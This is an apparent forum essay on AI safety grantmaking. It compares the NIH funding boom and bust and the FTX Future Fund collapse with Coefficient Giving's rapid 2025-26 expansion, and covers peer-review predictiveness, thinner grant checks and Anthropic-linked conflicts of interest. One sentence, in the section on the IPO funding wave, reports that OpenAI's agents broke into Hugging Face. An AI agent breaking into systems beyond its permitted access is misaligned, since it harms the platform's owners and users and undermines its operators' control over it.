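The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, is more like an AI safety funder. It makes grants, dominates its field, and has to guess which research will matter. It has also had a funding boom and bust without a scandal, so it can help show what scarcity does by itself.

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or 66 per cent after adjusting for the cost of research, and then nearly froze it. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, examined the results. During the boom about a quarter of applications succeeded. From 2003 to 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent, but researchers applied more, because those who feared losing their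 laboratories sent in several proposals. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award.

The boom seems to have been disappointing. American biomedical publications kept rising after 1999, but not much faster than before. Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2023) calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and describes pressure to spend money before each year ended, which sounds a lot like the complaints about the Future Fund.

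But the bust didn't bring the careful habits we would expect from the argument about FTX. Sampat describes more researchers competing for limited grants, and worries about excessive competition and the rigour of the research. The NIH's old faults, such as its bias against new investigators and its reviewers' dislike of unusual ideas, lasted through both the boom and the bust. He admits it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, but he suspects that none of this was good for innovative research. Freeman and Van Reenen also feared that researchers would choose safe, fashionable topics to please reviewers.

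*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that the number of applicants for NIH grants rose from about 60,000 in the five years to 2003 to just under 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while the number who won grants stayed at about 27,500. The share of applicants who won grants therefore fell from about 46 per cent to 31 per cent, but this is not proof that the NIH had become better at choosing whom to fund.

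Young researchers suffered much of the harm. The boom had drawn them into training, and they finished when there were fewer grants to apply for. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that the number of postdoctoral researchers grew rapidly during the doubling without a matching increase in permanent faculty posts. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* argues that the size and speed of the doubling surprised biomedical scientists, so few young researchers could have predicted it.

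Freeman and Van Reenen think funders should favour the younger of two equally good applicants. Researchers learn from the work a grant pays for, and a younger person has more years to use what they learn. If they are right, the LTFF's higher bar did more damage than one would estimate from the scores of the rejected projects, because it mainly affected students and recent graduates. Their argument is weaker in AI safety if advanced AI arrives soon, since nobody would then have many years to use what they learn.

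The NIH's bust was much milder than the loss of the Future Fund. The NIH's real budget in 2007 was about 7 or 11 per cent below its 2004 level, depending on the measure of inflation, whereas the Future Fund went from planning its next grants to paying nothing within a week. A sharper shock might force people to rethink more, or it might just do more damage. NIH applicants are also mostly academics with few other ways to pay for a laboratory, which helps explain why they kept applying. Many safety researchers can get a job at a technology company, so more of them may leave.

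### Can reviewers tell which projects to cut?

A shortage of money can improve grants by selection only if funders can tell which projects are weakest. Medical research offers an unusually large test of whether they can, because NIH expert panels give each application a percentile score and researchers can look up what the grant produced.

An early analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores from review panels produced more publications, citations and patents. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. This held even among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, so the panels were doing more than rewarding well-known researchers.

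*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data. The earlier analysis had included grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile, which by then had little chance of funding. The new analysis covered only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent, where modern panels have to make their difficult choices. Within that group, scores explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited one had the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations at all.

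The two findings are compatible. Grants with better scores have better results on average, but results vary so much that the score is a very weak predictor of how any particular grant will turn out. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can pick out proposals with serious flaws, but reviewers can't rank the good ones well.

A funder that already rejects bad proposals and then has to halve its budget faces this second task. Scores that explain 1 per cent of the variation in results have a correlation of about 0.1 with those results. As a rule of thumb, choosing by such scores gains about a tenth of what a perfect ranking would add to a random choice. Suppose the funder has to keep four of its eight projects, which are worth 52 units in total. A perfect ranking would keep 34 units and a random choice would keep 26 on average, so the funder should expect to keep a little under 27. It loses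 almost half the value, and the average project improves from 6.5 units to about 6.7, which is too small a change to notice.

Citations are a poor measure of whether research was worth doing, so the panels may have been better or worse judges than this suggests. Papers are sometimes cited because they are fashionable, and reviewers know what is fashionable, so citations could overstate how well the panels judged the research.

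AI safety funders might do better or worse than the NIH. Most NIH panels contain specialists in the subject, while an LTFF manager may be judging mathematics they haven't followed. But in a small field, grantmakers often know the applicants and can ask their colleagues about them, though this also makes it easier to favour friends. When Open Philanthropy ranked its recent grants, its staff had been able to watch some of the projects for up to 18 months, and judging a project after watching it is easier than predicting from a proposal. I trust that ranking more than a panel's scores, at least for the older grants.

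The LTFF had the harder job because, when it raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5, it had to choose among applications it had already judged good enough to fund. Nobody has tested whether projects scored 2.6 do better than those scored 2.2. A dominant funder's mistakes are also hard to detect. If the only fund that would consider a project scores it 2.4, the project probably never happens, so there is no result to show that the fund was wrong.

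Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could save time by identifying the best fifth of applications and then choosing among them by lottery. A safety funder could do the same with applications close to its threshold. It would lose very little if its scores there are as uninformative as the NIH's, and by following up both the winners and the losers, it would finally learn how much good its marginal grants do.

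## Did restraint last when money returned?

If the FTX collapse taught funders and grantees better habits, those habits should have survived when money became plentiful again. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, more than doubled its main AI safety spending in 2025 and expected to nearly triple it in 2026. This growth makes a decent but imperfect test, because many funders had meanwhile come to think that AI could transform the world within a few years, which gave them a good reason to spend faster.

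### Cheaper events and a closed office

Most of the visible savings came while money was still short. CEA cut the cost of EA Global by about a fifth per attendee. If the 2023 London conference was typical, little of that saving can have come from travel grants, which took less than 6 per cent of its budget. Catering and the venue took about 65 per cent, so the organisers probably saved on rooms and food, which is roughly what the critics of 2022 had wanted. But CEA had to cut spending then whatever its staff believed, so the cost per attendee in 2026 would be much better evidence of whether their habits had changed.

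The end of new student stipends in 2024 is a stronger example, since Open Philanthropy could still afford them.

Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023, mainly because its leaders had doubts about growing the field. Those doubts would have been a reason to close the offices even if money were plentiful, so the closure was a more serious kind of restraint than cutting small expenses. But Lightcone still had its hotel, and the renovation cost more than four times as much as a year of the offices, so the closure wasn't a turn to frugality.

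In early 2024, the blogger Ozy Brennan criticized what people in the effective altruism movement had come to admire. Brennan argued that travel, adventure and famous company are high-status, and so is saving the world, which makes it easy to confuse them. The expense of yachting, for example, bothered Brennan less than somebody thinking effective altruists ought to be doing it. Brennan didn't object to high costs as such, had long wanted effective altruist charities to pay well above the non-profit average, and accepted that a wise funder might make 99 bets that fail to get one that succeeds.

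A smaller budget doesn't fix that, because people can admire glamour just as much when they can't afford it. jenn thought the old dynamics had never left and feared that new money might make them much worse. Neither writer offers figures, but their view is compatible with CEA's savings, since organisations could have cut spending while people's tastes stayed the same.

### Three and a half times the money in 2025

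Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made about $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, says the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same". If he is right, the added money did about as much good per dollar as the 2024 grants.

Coefficient Giving's team multiplied its spending by three and a half and reported no loss of quality, which counts against the view that more money means worse grants. The funder in the earlier example would have to accept weaker projects if its budget grew. Coefficient Giving's team could avoid this only if plenty of equally good projects had been going without money.

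Hazell's explanation is that the team had been short of staff. Suppose one grantmaker has time to investigate 20 proposals a year and finds 5 worth funding. Three grantmakers can investigate 60 and find 15, so spending triples and the average grant is as good as before. In its review of 2024, Coefficient Giving had already admitted that it was spending too slowly on technical safety, partly because it struggled to hire senior people. So some of the apparent restraint in 2024 was a failure to find good things to fund.

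But this is the funder's early judgement of its own grants. Research paid for in late 2025 had hardly begun when Hazell made the comparison. He also wasn't on the technical team. He spent two and a half years on the AI governance and policy team and left in early 2026, according to his *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). He was also trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and the case for hiring more of them is stronger if their grants are as good as the old ones.

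A second limit of the comparison, which may matter more, is that the technical team roughly tripled its headcount over the same period, to three grant investigators, so the money per investigator rose only from about $40 million to $47 million. People worried in 2022 because money was growing faster than anyone's ability to check what it paid for. If the grantmaker in the example gets three times the money and no colleagues, she must fund weaker proposals from the same 20, rush through 60, or leave money unspent. Hazell's figures don't show what a funder does when its money grows much faster than its staff.

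### Faster decisions in 2026

In 2026 the money did grow faster than the number of people. The first two rows of this table overlap because the grants reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) include the technical team's.

| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $40 million | over $140 million | not published |
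| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to the work in the second row. That is about $11 million a day, roughly ten times the Future Fund's average pace in early 2022. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was larger than the Future Fund's total commitments to all causes by June 2022.

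Staff numbers grew much more slowly. Hazell compared old copies of the team list and estimated that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. He also estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full-time. If they together direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Hazell had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund be rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

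Coefficient Giving responded partly by shortening its investigations and removing some steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. By Beckstead's account, even the supposedly reckless Future Fund required more checks. The number of approvals is a poor measure of care, and Coefficient Giving's investigators may examine projects much more closely than the Future Fund's regrantors did. Still, its procedure has moved toward the lighter checking that worried people in 2022.

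One grant shows the new speed. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after its first conversation with him. Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so nobody needed to spend long checking his ability. Whether top mathematicians will do useful safety work is a harder question, and at this price a slightly better answer would have been worth a good deal of staff time. (Twelve days doesn't reveal how many hours the staff spent.)

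Hazell thought the changes went beyond one funder. In a comment on *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers*, he wrote that AI safety grantmakers seemed to require less rigorous investigations than they had a year earlier. He stressed that this was subjective. But he knew many of the people involved and was sympathetic to them, so his remark is better evidence than the same one from a hostile outsider.

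Less rigour isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a grantmaker makes ten grants a year, of which nine turn out well. If she halves the time she spends investigating each, she makes 20, of which 16 turn out well. Her failure rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but she has added seven good projects and three failures. If the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account, and the failures merely achieve nothing, she should speed up. That would change only if each failure did more than twice as much harm as a good project does good.

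Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If AI progress is as fast as it expects, funders who wait will achieve less with their money.

Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, and an argument in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests that it means this. The May 2026 post, by one of the funder's team leaders, warned that without more grantmakers, millions of dollars would go unspent for another year. In a comment, the blogger Scott Alexander said he found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, including MATS and METR, a group that tests what AI models can do. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary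 staff distribute millions of dollars in a month or two on common-sense grounds. He argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm.

The team leader gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want other donors, have received a grant too recently for a new investigation, or be waiting in the queue. It might also be able to do good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. A funder that had stopped caring about value would not need that last reason. The queue supports Alexander, though, because a funder could quickly renew a grant to a well-known group with a good record.

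The shortage of staff also changed who could ask for money. Coefficient Giving closed an open request for AI governance proposals, partly so that its grantmakers could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. This may well produce better organisations, but it removes one way for people the grantmakers don't know to seek funding, as happened when the Future Fund closed its open call and relied on regranting.

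George Rosenfeld, who criticized free spending in 2022, is now deputy director for this part of Coefficient Giving's work and helped lead the project that sped up its grants. A person can dislike paying for students' restaurant dinners and still want quick decisions about research. His role makes it less likely that everyone at the funder has forgotten the earlier argument.

### Is it 2022 again?

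In May 2026, Abraham Rowe wrote that the feelings he had during the boom were coming back. His essay, *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, mixes things he had seen with how they made him feel.

Employers had offered him jobs that they called impactful and that paid far more than he needed, but he could see no clear benefit to the world. People told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. Many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. He was afraid of losing the movement he had loved, and he disliked finding the easy jobs tempting. He was leaving his own job to start a charity and sensed that people thought this was a mistake.

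Rowe names no employer, so nobody can check whether the jobs were as useless as they looked to him. One reader asked for concrete evidence of the claims about influence. Rowe also seems to exaggerate when he recalls that a project needed little more than "a pulse" and the right vocabulary to get funded during the boom, since the Future Fund's open call rejected nearly everyone. The commenter Denkenberger pointed out that global poverty and animal welfare had large funding gaps throughout the FTX period, and Rowe agreed that he had overgeneralized.

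About six months before FTX failed, he drafted a post about the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a candidate heavily backed by Bankman-Fried's money. He warned in it that a single bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation, but he never published it. One good private warning isn't much of a record, but it shows that his unease about 2022 began before the collapse.

The forum user Mjreard thought the kindest explanation was that other people disagreed with Rowe about what does the most good, and wondered whether he was nostalgic. Mjreard preferred to argue about particular projects. Disagreement about what does the most good is a fair answer to the complaint about San Francisco, since living near the AI companies may help someone whose job is to influence them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about well-paid jobs with no visible purpose, because if those jobs have a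 purpose, somebody should be able to explain it. Rowe noted that nobody had yet offered him $10,000 to spend time in the Bahamas, and he wasn't sure whether he was describing a real decline or mourning a change that always comes with money.

Others disagreed about whether pretenders had returned. One commenter had noticed more people and organisations feigning interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding. Hazell had expected people to try to fool him as a grantmaker, but found it "far less of an issue" than he had feared. He met many more applicants than most people do, so his experience probably deserves more weight. But he left before most of the growth in 2026, and he wouldn't have noticed anyone who succeeded in fooling him.

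In a comment on Rowe's essay, Marcus Abramovitch wrote that people in AI safety tend to respond to problems by spending more on raises, perks, nicer offices and fancier events, and that they often seem to spend recklessly because they have more money than they need. He wanted them to accept some sacrifice, such as longer hours, and to publish more of their reasoning instead of keeping it in private documents. When asked how much good a secretive grant with high salaries would have to do to be justified, he said he had no formula but that the standard should be a lot higher. He also suggested that people with power have an old friend with no reason to agree with them, to keep them in check.

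Abramovitch isn't a neutral observer. He mentions elsewhere on the forum that he works at Mechanize, an AI company whose founders favour nearly the opposite course from most effective altruists, and that he spends much of his spare time on animal welfare. Neither fact makes him wrong, but he also names no reckless purchase, which is a bigger weakness in his argument. Critics in 2022 could point to the Bahamas fellowships or a $50,000 award for a teenager, and nothing in this exchange is as specific.

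Outsiders can check one of his complaints, that AI safety treats "money moved" as its measure of success. According to the post advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, new hires would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving says that moving money isn't its ultimate goal and that it puts impact first when the two conflict, but its account of the expansion opens with the dollar totals. Because dollars are easier to count than impact, even a careful funder will be tempted to judge its staff by how much money they move.

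It has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, including for computing power and competitive salaries. High pay may be necessary when grantees compete with AI companies for staff, but it is still a reversal of 2023, when grantees had to think about what they could do without.

### The money still to come

All this happened before most of Anthropic's employees could sell their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story on KSL, reports that the company's stock market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. At the listing price, the seven founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

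Anthropic has also promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. Little of that may go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) says the company plans to keep much of its safety research in-house and mentions AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the fund. Employees' gifts look more promising for safety groups. About half the staff are in a donation-matching scheme, and some early employees could have their donations matched three to one.

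Abramovitch trusts many of the employees but not the founders, because he knows of no legal mechanism that binds them and thinks billionaires rarely keep such promises. He offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Sam Anschell, who has worked at Coefficient Giving, is more optimistic. In *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* (2026), he wrote that he would be more surprised if effective altruist funding in 2028 were less than double its 2025 level than if it were more than eight times that level. This was his personal view, but funders are clearly preparing for a large increase.

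### Do funders still talk about FTX?

Coefficient Giving's account of its expansion attributes the new pace to the speed of AI progress and the prospect of new donors, and doesn't mention FTX. Journalists and forum users draw the comparison with FTX more often. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that likely recipients, including Coefficient Giving, were still "all too aware of the spectre of FTX". (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) The article also reports that Anschell advises organisations to start investing in "high-integrity conduct", since an influx of Anthropic money would bring more press attention.

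The lesson people mention most readily is not to rely on one donor. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned this. In AI safety they haven't been able to act on it much, because Good Ventures still dominates the funding. Another lesson, about clawbacks, may not apply to donations of Anthropic shares. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back such donations if the shares were honestly earned, even if the whole industry collapsed.

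But a fall in AI shares could shrink many donors' fortunes at once. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a safety group funded by Coefficient Giving. OpenAI called in Redwood after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If shares fell because investors saw that AI had stopped improving, groups like Redwood would have less money but perhaps also less to do, whereas if shares fell because of a serious accident, the field would lose money just when it needed more.

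Anthropic's money also creates a more direct conflict of interest than FTX's did. Some safety researchers have to judge Anthropic, whereas they didn't have to judge FTX, which owned Anthropic shares but was mainly a cryptocurrency business. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the latest version of the policy, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer.

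Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This addresses their private gain, but a group that criticises Anthropic may still worry about what its own donors think. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test from outside, because a funder could also reject the group because it thinks the campaign is ineffective.

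One forum user proposed that organisations identify how much of their money comes from people with a large stake in AI companies, which would take little effort. Another called this the bare minimum. The checks people wanted after FTX mostly tested whether a donor's money was honestly made. Donors from Anthropic could pass them all, and their grantees could still hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.
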